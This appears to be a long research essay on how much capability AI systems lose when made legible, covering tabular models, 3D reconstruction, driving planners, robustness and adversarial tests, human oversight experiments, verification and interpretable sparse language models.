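Kumo-Tabular is a foundation model, a large network trained in advance on many tables. It predicts the missing labels in a new table from the labelled rows, without further training. Models of this kind hold the top ten places. Their lead is recent, since in 2025 Erickson and colleagues found them dominant only on small datasets.

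The EBM would lose to the best foundation model on almost every dataset, but usually by a modest amount. The last column implies that its error is roughly 1.2 times Kumo-Tabular's and 1.04 times LightGBM's. These ratios are approximate because they come from averages over datasets with different error measures, but they are far below the ImageNet ratios given later.

The gap is wider in regression, where models predict quantities instead of categories. On TabArena's 13 regression datasets, XGBoost rates 294 points above the EBM and should win about 84% of the time. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the EBM had a better average rank than XGBoost on datasets from another public collection, so which model wins can depend on the choice of datasets.

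Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex networks had not made much progress on many noisy problems because they could not. The new leaderboard is evidence against the strong version of that claim, since foundation models now win consistently across tabular problems that include many noisy ones. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which noise keeps the capability lost by using a legible model small.

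Foundation models may also help build readable models that predict better. *Selecting Feature Interactions* describes a method that uses a foundation model to decide which combinations of columns an additive model should include. This improved the additive model's predictions and narrowed its gap with black boxes. Similarly, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) found in *NeuroRule* that, on three medical datasets, rules fitted to a network's answers often did better than rules fitted to the original labels.

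Rudin has proposed forbidding black boxes in some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The benchmark results support at least the milder rule, because the loss in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to large and nobody can reliably predict it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that, for classification, measurable properties of a dataset did not even predict which readable method would do best.

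### Reconstructing a scene from photographs

Software can work out the shape of a building from ordinary photographs without recognising that it is a building. The main steps follow from the geometry of a camera, so engineers can derive them instead of training a model to learn them from examples.

Suppose a point is X metres to the right of a camera and Z metres in front of it. It appears at horizontal position f × X/Z in the photograph, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the camera moves b metres to the right, the point appears at f × (X − b)/Z. The difference between the two positions is d = f × b/Z, and therefore

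Z = f × b/d

If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves half a metre and a point shifts 25 pixels in the image, the point is 1,000 × 0.5/25 = 20 metres away.

Usually the software does not know how the camera moved, so it has to calculate that as well. It proceeds as follows:

1. It finds distinctive points in each photograph and describes the patch around each one, for instance with SIFT, the hand-designed rule that records edges in eight directions.
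2. It matches points whose descriptors are similar.
3. It picks five matches at random, calculates the camera movement they imply, and counts how many other matches agree. It repeats this many times and keeps the movement with the most support.
4. It calculates the position of each point in space.
5. It adjusts all the cameras and points together to minimise the squared distances between where the points appear and where the equations place them. Engineers call this bundle adjustment.

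Only the first two steps depend on appearance, and the third corrects many of their mistakes. If half the matches are wrong, a random set of five has a 1 in 32 chance of being entirely correct, so about 145 attempts give a 99% chance of finding at least one correct set. A descriptor can therefore produce many wrong matches without ruining the result. Object recognition has no equation that can be used to detect a wrong descriptor.

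The descriptor's task is also narrower than in object recognition. Csurka and colleagues explain that features for reconstruction must locate the same physical point precisely in different photographs, and engineers know much about how a change of viewpoint or light affects a patch. SIFT estimates each patch's size and main direction, then describes the patch at a standard size and orientation. A later version, DSP-SIFT, combines descriptions from patches of several sizes around the same point.

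Hand-designed features therefore stayed competitive long after AlexNet. In 2017, Schönberger and colleagues found that advanced versions of SIFT performed as well as or better than learned descriptors in full reconstructions. Learned descriptors were often better at matching isolated patches, but this did not reliably improve the finished reconstruction. In 2021, Jin and colleagues measured how accurately whole systems recovered the cameras' positions and found that classical methods with carefully chosen settings could still beat supposedly better learned ones. Some earlier comparisons had evidently favored learned methods because the classical ones were badly tuned.

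The exception has since weakened. VGGT (Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a single large network that takes up to hundreds of photographs and directly outputs the camera positions and the distance to every pixel. In one test with ten photographs per scene, it scored about 85 out of 100 for the accuracy of its camera estimates. COLMAP, a standard classical program, scored about 45 even with the help of learned matching, and was much slower.

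Ten photographs with limited overlap are difficult for classical methods, which need the same points to appear in several pictures. A network can fill the gaps with what it has learned about rooms and streets. Classical geometry does much better with many overlapping photographs, and the correct camera positions for that test came from classical software that had processed the complete videos.

Hand-derived geometry also still improves the learned system. When Wang and colleagues added bundle adjustment after VGGT, its score rose from about 85 to more than 90. People can check this final step, but they cannot read the network that precedes it. When the input is a few photographs, a wholly hand-engineered system is now much less capable than a learned one.

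### Planning a drive when someone else does the seeing

A planner decides where a self-driving car should go over the next few seconds. NuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded city driving, tests planners in simulation. It supplies the map, the state of the traffic lights and the positions of other road users, so the planner doesn't have to interpret camera images. A score out of 100 combines safety, progress and comfort, and a collision that is the car's fault can reduce the score for a scene to zero.

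Dauner and colleagues introduced a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed in 2023. It finds the centre line of the lane along the route and creates 15 candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds with three positions (on the centre line and one metre to either side). It assumes that other road users will keep their present speed and direction, simulates each candidate for four seconds, and scores the results with rules much like the benchmark's own. The car follows the best candidate, or brakes hard if even that one would soon lead to a collision.

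A formula from traffic research sets the speed:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* the gap the car should keep, and a the maximum acceleration. For a car at 10 metres per second with a target of 15, a desired gap of 16 metres and a = 1, an actual gap of 20 metres gives 1 − 0.20 − 0.64 = 0.16, so the car speeds up slightly. An actual gap of 16 metres gives −0.20, so the car slows down. An engineer can trace any decision to one of the 15 candidates and see which rule lowered the scores of the others.

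PDM-Closed scored 93 when other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 92 when they reacted to the car. The best purely learned planner in the same comparison scored 73 and 72. The team then won the 2023 nuPlan challenge with a hybrid version. The challenge also rewarded predicting a human driver's path several seconds ahead, which PDM-Closed did badly. The hybrid added a small network for the later part of that prediction, while the rules still controlled the driving.

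Learned planners now nearly match rule-based ones, and planners that combine learning with rules do slightly better. The table compares PDM-Closed with Diffusion Planner, a network that Zheng and colleagues presented in 2025. In the last row, hand-written rules refine the network's output.

| Planner | Standard scenes, others replay | Standard scenes, others react | Hard scenes, others replay | Hard scenes, others react |
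| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 92 | 65 | 75 |
| Diffusion Planner alone | 90 | 83 | 76 | 69 |
| Diffusion Planner with rules | 94 | 93 | 79 | 82 |

The hard scenes exaggerate the weakness of PDM-Closed, because researchers chose them by running PDM-Closed and keeping the scenes where it scored worst. On standard scenes, the fully legible planner scores only about one point below the hybrid and beats the network alone.

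PDM-Closed owes some of its success to the benchmark. The planner's scoring rules resemble the benchmark's, and most of the recorded scenes require little more than following a lane at a sensible speed. None of the planner's 15 candidates changes lane, so it cannot drive around a broken-down lorry that blocks the road. Hallgarten and colleagues built a test from situations like this in 2024, and neither rule-based nor learned planners handled them reliably. Engineers could add lane changes to the list, but each new type of manoeuvre requires more candidates and more rules for choosing between them.

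A real car also has to detect other road users first, and hand-engineered pedestrian detectors had fallen well behind learned ones by 2018. If the detector misses a pedestrian, PDM-Closed will plan as though the road were clear. The planner's legibility would help investigators establish that it acted correctly on wrong information, but would not explain why the detector failed.

### What these cases have in common

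The successful legible systems use inputs that people or other systems have already largely interpreted. For example, a clerk has recorded the number of previous offences, or a separate system has located every car. In object recognition, producing such descriptions from pixels is most of the task. A small capability gap on tabular data or in planning therefore applies to one stage of a larger system, and the complete system may still depend on a network that nobody can read.

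Legible systems for tables and planning start from meaningful inputs. Many tables are also noisy, which limits how much any model can gain from extra complexity. Planning has a short list of options and an agreed way to score them. Reconstruction starts from pixels, but an exact physical law lets the software discard wrong matches.

Weather forecasting is a good test of these conditions. Its inputs are meaningful quantities such as temperature, pressure and wind. Physicists know the main equations, and experts have spent decades turning them into forecasting programs. Learned models still compete well with these programs, which suggests that meaningful inputs and a known physical law aren't enough to ensure that a legible system loses little or nothing.

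Learned weather models overtook physics-based models on many measures. In 2023 Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. GraphCast still depended on physics-based modelling, because it was trained on a historical record that combines observations with a physical model.

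Weather forecasting probably differs from reconstruction in how well computers can solve the equations. The camera equations are nearly exact and take little computation. Simulating every cloud in a global weather model would take too much, so engineers replace small-scale processes with approximate formulas, and a network can learn to correct the errors in those formulas. A known law therefore keeps a legible system from losing capability only if a computer can solve it accurately at the scale the task requires. Exact rules are also not enough when there are too many possibilities to check, as in chess, where learned networks have improved the best engines.

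## Do legible systems fail more predictably?

A developer might accept a less accurate system if it failed less often in new conditions, or if people could foresee and repair its failures more easily. Researchers have found that people can predict a small readable model's outputs better than an opaque model's, and that concepts users can check have sometimes helped them resist a model's mistakes. But hand-designed features have not clearly protected vision systems from unfamiliar photographs or deliberate tampering, and in experiments with 3,800 people, transparency often made a serious error harder to correct. There is a stronger theoretical case that legible systems make proof and repair easier, but there is little experimental evidence on repair.

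### New photographs of the same things

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it is used on. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) studies a very mild one. The researchers built a new test set by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, starting with Flickr photographs from about the same period. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 photographs and picked those showing a given class. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers chose ten photographs that workers had picked about as often as the original ones, and removed mislabeled ones by hand.

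Every model did worse on the new photographs. The table shows top-1 accuracy for a Fisher vector pipeline, AlexNet and the network with the best original score.

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop | Share of accuracy lost | Growth in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 points | 31% | 1.2 times |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points | 22% | 1.3 times |
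| Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points | 13% | 1.6 times |

The pipeline lost the largest share of its accuracy, while the best network's error rate grew by the largest proportion. Both results largely reflect where the models started, because a drop of about 11 points is a large share of a low accuracy and a large increase on a low error rate. The gap between the pipeline and the best network hardly changed, from 47.8 points on the original test to 48.1 on the new one.

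A fairer test asks whether the pipeline did better than its original score would predict. Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to all their models:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

Fisher vectors scored 24.1%, above the 18.8% that the straight line predicts, but this apparent robustness disappears on a scale that fits the data better. The straight line fits low scores badly, and it predicts an accuracy below zero for any model that originally scored below 18%. Recht and colleagues got a better fit on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into standard deviations of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A probit line through AlexNet and the best network predicts 25.3% for Fisher vectors, slightly more than they achieved.

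They also describe a simple model that would produce such a line. Each photograph has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. They don't offer this as the true explanation, but it shows that Fisher vectors could have behaved just like a less skilled network. A serious weakness of the comparison is that the researchers had to write their own Fisher vector code, and its top-5 accuracy was 17 points below the published figure. A pipeline as good as those of 2012 might have behaved differently.

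Nobody had foreseen how far accuracy would drop for either kind of system. When Recht and colleagues chose the photographs that workers had picked most often, average accuracy rose to about two points above the original. The easier and harder photographs all had correct labels and came from the same pool, yet choosing among them changed accuracy by 14 points. The researchers could not explain what made some photographs harder.

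On a new test set of CIFAR-10's small photographs, the accuracy of a classifier that used fixed random features fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, while the best neural network's fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar and shifted data. The tests included methods other than neural networks, such as random forests, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers, but these worked directly on pixels, so the results are weak evidence about hand-designed descriptors.

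Evidence for tabular data is also thin, even though readable models are strongest there. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine large pretrained networks. All did worse under distribution shift, by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the kind of shift, and they followed the relationship that researchers had already found for classical models. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of additive models like the explainable boosting machine, calls it a largely unanswered question whether interpretable models generalise differently.

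Developers can guard against some unfamiliar inputs without making the whole system readable. Abràmoff and colleagues describe a separate algorithm that checks the focus, colour balance and exposure of the photographs before IDx-DR looks for disease, so that staff can retake bad ones. An end-to-end network could use the same check.

### Deliberate changes to a photograph

An attacker can often change a network's answer by altering pixels so slightly that people hardly notice. One standard attack, the fast gradient sign method, works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error. It then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

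altered photograph = photograph + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

A readable classifier can be just as vulnerable. Suppose a linear classifier adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by two brightness levels typically moves the total by only about 2, because the changes mostly cancel out. Anyone who can read the weights can work out by hand that giving each change the same sign as its pixel's weight moves the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 200.

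Hand-designed features might still help if they discard such small changes. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested this with HOG, the rule that counts edges by direction. They altered CIFAR-10 photographs to fool the network VGG, rather than HOG, and gave them to classifiers that used HOG features. With the best HOG settings, changes of at most 4 brightness levels out of 255 lowered one classifier's accuracy from 86% to 60% and another's from 72% to 60%. The accuracy of AlexNet, also not the target, fell from 90% to 77% on photographs altered to fool VGG.

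The larger drops are probably inflated, because Hsain and colleagues scored the classifiers on the photographs they had trained on. The classifier that scored 86% had largely memorised them. With one group of settings, it scored 74% on its training photographs but 33% in a separate check on new ones. A linear classifier is a better guide, since it scored about 42% on its training photographs and 41% on new ones. The attack lowered its accuracy to 27%. That drop of 15 points is close to AlexNet's 13, but it is a much larger share of the classifier's original accuracy.

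Other results are mixed. Hsain and colleagues cite a study in which direct attacks badly degraded HOG classifiers for orthopaedic disease, and researchers have also designed attacks on image search systems that use SIFT. But Hsain and colleagues cite another study in which a system combining HOG and SIFT was right 81% of the time under a strong attack, compared with 70% for VGG. That system only had to tell cats from dogs, and its unusual architecture may explain the advantage better than its features do.

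A system may also look robust only because the attack used to test it works poorly against it. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), classifiers with many fixed random features were often more robust than small networks against attacks that follow the gradient. A different attack, which estimates the harmful direction by trying small changes, reduced the random-feature classifiers' accuracy much further.

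The same problem affects the most encouraging result, which concerns eye disease. In *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images*, Shah, Lynch and colleagues (2018) compared a network that diagnoses directly from a photograph with a system that first detects named lesions. They tested both on photographs altered to fool a third network, which also diagnosed directly. According to Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023), in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, accuracy fell by 45% for the direct network and by 0.6% for the lesion-based system.

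This is good evidence that attacks designed for one kind of system may not work on another, but weaker evidence that detecting named lesions makes a system robust. The lesion detectors are themselves networks, and an attacker with access to them could attack them directly. Several of the researchers also worked for IDx, which makes a lesion-based system.

### Foreseeing failures by reading

Reading a short model can reveal odd behaviour before it causes harm. For example, CORELS produced a four-line rule list for predicting re-arrest in Florida. The list predicts no arrest for a woman aged 20 with two previous offences, but predicts an arrest once she turns 21, because its rule about two or three offences covers only ages 21 to 23. Anyone can find this by reading the list, but an average test score would not reveal it. Similarly, an engineer can tell from the candidate paths listed in the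 driving planner PDM-Closed that the planner cannot change lane.

Both systems are small and have meaningful inputs. Reading helped much less with the Fisher vector pipeline, whose horse classifier relied on a tag that nobody had noticed.

Researchers can sometimes predict how learned networks will behave, too. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks. Several rules fitted the training data perfectly but gave different answers on unfamiliar data. The team examined attention patterns, which show how strongly a transformer draws on each part of its input. Using only the patterns on familiar data, they could predict which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar data. Some of these patterns suppressed the rule they predicted, so a pattern can help predict a behaviour without explaining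 it.

These were tiny networks with a short list of possible rules. For larger models, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting such failures a significant challenge for current methods. Where a short rule list is accurate enough to use, reading it is still a much more dependable way to foresee a failure.

### Do people catch a transparent model's mistakes?

Legibility can also help during use, if the person using a model notices when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used two features or eight, but for nearly every apartment, all participants saw the same prediction, so any difference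 in behaviour came from the presentation.

Participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, which is direct evidence that a small transparent model is easier to predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features, even though the model was usually more accurate than they were.

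One experiment used two apartments to test whether people would catch a model's mistake in predicting prices. One apartment had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and ignored the unusual combination, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the per-bathroom weight on the screen corrected the prediction less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to the American average.

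The disadvantage of transparency seems to come from showing people too much information. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the transparent version then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared. A warning about unusual inputs may therefore help more than displaying the weights, and developers can add one to an opaque model too.

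Newer studies of concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then a label, are somewhat more favourable. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people. Each participant classified ten items, two of which the model got wrong. The model used only six concepts, far fewer than most such models use.

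In one experiment, people judged whether emails were fraudulent after seeing a model's label. When the model was wrong, people who also saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. This is a clear benefit for oversight, although overall accuracy was about the same in both groups. Letting people edit the concepts brought no significant further benefit.

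The other experiment asked people to tell two species of sparrow apart. Participants who edited at least one concept were right 86% of the time overall, compared with 79% for people who saw only the label. But about a third of those who could edit concepts never did, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

When the model misidentified a sparrow, participants who had edited concepts were right 65% of the time. The published averages imply about 55% for people who saw only the label and 69% for people with no AI, though rounding could shift either figure by four or five points. The concepts may therefore have undone some of the harm from the model's wrong answers without making people more accurate on these cases than they were without AI.

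Expertise does not seem to solve the problem. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 dermatology experts to diagnose skin conditions with a concept model. Those who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, and those who did not were right 78.0% of the time. With so few experts, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. In a larger test, 104 lay people played blackjack with a model's advice. Seeing the model's concepts improved their accuracy. Editing the concepts increased agreement with the model but did not significantly improve accuracy, and Furby and colleagues think some players trusted the model too much.

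Readable explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples seemed to make predictions easier to interpret but were associated with more reliance on incorrect recommendations. This finding is relevant to prototype networks, which justify a label by showing similar training photographs.

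Most of these experiments tested people who handled one case after another. A safety inspector would instead study a model for days before anyone used it, and might well question a weight of $350,000 per bathroom. Rudin describes power engineers who found faults in their data by reading a model. This is encouraging, but it is one team's experience rather than a controlled test.

### What a proof can establish

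A proof can cover every possible input, including those not in any test. For the Florida rule list, anyone can check that an extra previous offence never changes the prediction from "arrest" to "no arrest", because there are only a few combinations of age, sex and offences to consider.

It is also easy to prove how large a change a linear classifier can withstand, though the proof doesn't make the classifier more robust. If every pixel may change by up to ε, the total can change by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the example with 10,000 pixels, that sum is 100. A photograph whose total is 150 above the threshold is therefore safe from any change of one brightness level per pixel, but not from changes of two levels.

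Engineers can also prove facts about larger programs, though this takes more work. For example, the operating-system kernel seL4 has thousands of lines of code and a computer-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires.

Networks are harder because most of their units behave in two different ways, passing on a positive total and turning a negative one into zero. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1. One unit returns x if it is positive, another returns −x if that is positive, and the network adds the results. The sum never exceeds 1, because only one unit can be active at a time. But each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges only shows that the sum is between 0 and 2. To prove the tighter limit, a program has to treat positive and negative x separately. With 300 units, there could be 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 10^90.

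Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking such networks is NP-complete, so every known method can require an enormous search in the worst case. They still proved useful properties of 300-unit networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The inputs were quantities such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers could write down what the network should do in a given situation.

By 2025, verification tools could handle some image networks with millions of weights. They quickly calculate bounds and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. But the largest AI models are thousands of times bigger, and the usual guarantee for an image network covers only small changes to one photograph. It shows that the network would still label the photograph "pedestrian" if the brightness changed slightly, not that the photograph contains a pedestrian or that the network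 would recognise a pedestrian in the next photograph.

Hand-written code doesn't solve that last problem. An engineer could prove that a HOG detector reports a person exactly when the weighted sum of its 3,780 numbers exceeds a threshold. To prove that it finds pedestrians, they would need a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels that handles people in wheelchairs, behind vans and on posters. Nobody has such a definition, and Recht and colleagues note that many ImageNet classes lack an exact definition even in words.

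Proof is most useful after another system has interpreted the scene. An engineer could prove that a planner always brakes when its simulation predicts a collision within two seconds. The planner could still fail to brake in time if the detector missed an object or the simulation was inaccurate.

### Repairing a known fault

An engineer who dislikes how the Florida list treats 21st birthdays can extend the second rule to cover ages 18 to 23. This changes predictions only for women aged 18 to 20 with two or three previous offences, because the original list already predicted an arrest for men of that age. Retraining a network to fix one fault can change many weights, so engineers have to test for new faults elsewhere. Even when engineers know exactly whom a repair affects, they need data to tell whether it improves accuracy.

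This advantage shrinks when the fault lies in trained weights. To stop the Fisher vector classifier from using the tag on horse photographs, engineers would probably remove the tags from the training data and retrain it, as they would with a network. IDx-DR falls in between. If its detector for fatty deposits reacts to a shiny membrane in young eyes, the developers can retrain only that detector, but they would then have to check the step that combines the detectors' outputs.

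Correcting a readable part of a model does not always correct its answer. In the studies by Furby and colleagues, people's edits often made the concepts more accurate, but the model's final answers mostly did not improve. The model weighted the concepts differently than people expected, so a doctor who corrects "scale" to "plaque" may find that the diagnosis stays the same or gets worse.

There is some direct evidence that people can repair a concept model. In an experiment that Furby and colleagues describe, participants chose which concepts to remove from a model after a shift had made some of them misleading. Their choices worked much better than random removal but slightly worse than further training. In another study, users of a document recommender improved its accuracy by 20% to 47% by editing the concepts it had inferred about them.

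Neither experiment measured whether legibility makes a system faster or safer to repair than an ordinary network. A direct test would give two teams the same fault to repair, one in a legible system and the other in an ordinary network of equal accuracy, and compare the time they took and the new errors they introduced.

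## How large is the cost for language models?

No hand-written program comes close to current language models at conversation, general question answering or writing software, so there is no pair of scores to compare, as there was on ImageNet. Researchers can instead train a language model under a constraint that makes part of it readable, then measure how much performance it loses or how much more computation it needs. Their estimates range from a loss of about 10% in average benchmark performance to 1,000 times the computation. Much of the difference seems to come from how much of the model has to be readable.

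These models are all transformers, the standard networks for language. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually predicts the next one. In each layer, an attention step copies information between tokens, and a step called an MLP then processes each token separately. Training lowers the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the correct token a high probability.

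### Removing most of the connections

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others and often responds to several unrelated things. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by forcing most weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

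Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task on its own. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. The researchers froze all nodes outside the circuit at their average values, so that those nodes carried no information about the input text. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

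One task is to close a string in Python, which has to end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron gives a positive signal for any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative signal for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention step uses the "any mark" signal to find the opening mark and copies its "double or single" signal to the current position.
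3. A positive copy makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative copy makes a single one more likely.

Attention gives each token a share proportional to e raised to the token's score. In a made-up example where the opening mark scores 5 and ten other tokens each score 0, the mark would get e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or 94%, of the attention, so the copied signal would be almost undiluted.

Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same loss. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

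Gao and colleagues also predicted a failure by reading a circuit. One model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and lead to too few closing brackets. Their prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar capability.

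These examples are favourable, though, because the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day examining each. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The total is 283 for the bracket circuit, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance.

### Why sparse models need so much computation

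Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that AI chips do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply whole blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered nonzero weights do not form useful blocks. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

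Training also requires calculating updates for weights that are currently zero, because any of them might grow enough to replace a nonzero one. Better software could reduce the waste, but Gao and colleagues think even specialised chips could not make such models as efficient as dense ones.

The method is also hard to scale. Gao and colleagues found that widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to interpret. But they had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and training on more text generally made the circuits larger. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, but consider interpretable frontier models infeasible with this method. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still described both scaling and the computation required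 as unsolved problems.

### Converting the penalty into years

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If sparse models benefited equally, the time they would need to reach today's dense performance at today's dense cost would be

years = log(compute penalty) / log(13)

This gives 1.8 years for a penalty of 100 and 2.7 years for a penalty of 1,000.

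The conversion is rough, partly because Epoch AI's estimate measures the price of getting answers from a model, while the penalty is in computation. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or a small model replaces a large one. The result also depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold reduction in computation for AlexNet over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, the same penalties would take about 9 to 13 years to overcome. This is probably too pessimistic, because the rate comes from vision networks before 2020 and leaves out cheaper hardware.

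The lag could also change over time. It would grow if the penalty rose with performance, as it did for LSTMs compared with transformers, or if new chips and training methods suited only dense models. Better software for sparse models would shorten it. If nobody can keep larger sparse models readable, waiting for cheaper computation will not close the gap.

### How much of a sparse model can people explain?

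Finding a small circuit for a chosen task does not show that people could understand the whole model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on the kind of text each model was trained on. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places.

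They then tested the rule on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. A rule that covered more than half of the text did not count.

About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable short description. In another pair of models, trained on simple stories, 9.6% did in the sparse version and 1.5% in the dense one. For Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, the figure was 0.4%. Sparse training therefore made weights much easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model still had no reliable short description.

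Some of those weights have so little effect that there is hardly anything to explain, and a better search might find rules for others. But even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter passed. The rules also explain only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### Limiting activity instead of connections

An approach with a smaller penalty keeps the connections but lets only a few neurons be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each MLP had 8,192 neurons, and the model kept only the eight most active for each token. A dense model reached the same loss with 1,024 neurons per MLP, so the readable model needed eight times as many.

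The researchers measured readability by having a language model describe each of 100 neurons and use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were 87% accurate for the sparse model and 61% for the dense one, compared with 50% for guessing. For most of the prompts the researchers examined, a few dozen neurons or fewer, typically about 12, were enough to reproduce the model's prediction.

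Korznikov and colleagues are optimistic about larger models. Across 35 small models, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required an MLP only about 2.3 times as wide to reach the same loss. But in the widest and sparsest model, 23% of the neurons were almost never active, so extra width may help less at larger sizes.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of sparse activity, a model called the ParityTransformer with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Before each MLP, the model replaces the incoming numbers with a sum of a few features from a very long fixed list. The MLP receives only this sum, so it cannot use information that is missing from the list.

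Mack and colleagues estimate that this makes training take 8 to 14 times as long. The 1.3-billion-parameter version needed 6.7 times as many tokens as a dense model to reach about the same loss, and each token took 1.22 times as long, so training took 8.2 times as long overall. For a 0.2-billion-parameter version, the factors were 9.4 and 1.47, for a total of 13.8. The penalty may therefore shrink with size, though two sizes are weak evidence. The larger dense model was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, which is very little, so the penalty relative to a fully trained model is unknown. At Epoch AI's rate, a penalty of 8 to 14 times would amount to 10 to 12 months.

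The ParityTransformer has a lower penalty than models with sparse weights, but it is also less legible. Its features have no names, and its attention steps are no easier to read. In automatic tests, descriptions of its features were less accurate than descriptions of features extracted from a dense model after training. Mack and colleagues tried placing the readable step before attention, but the results were harder to interpret.

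### Language models with named concepts

Concept-based language models apply concept bottlenecks to text. Strict versions often lose accuracy here too, according to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), so most developers add a second route for information the named concepts leave out.

The largest such model is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has 8 billion parameters, about 33,000 named concepts and about 101,000 unnamed ones. The last step is linear, so the score for each possible token splits exactly into three parts:

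score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

If "loan" scored 5 (an invented example), a user might find that 2 points came from a named concept such as "consumer finance", 2.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. The user could also suppress the named concept and see how the text changes.

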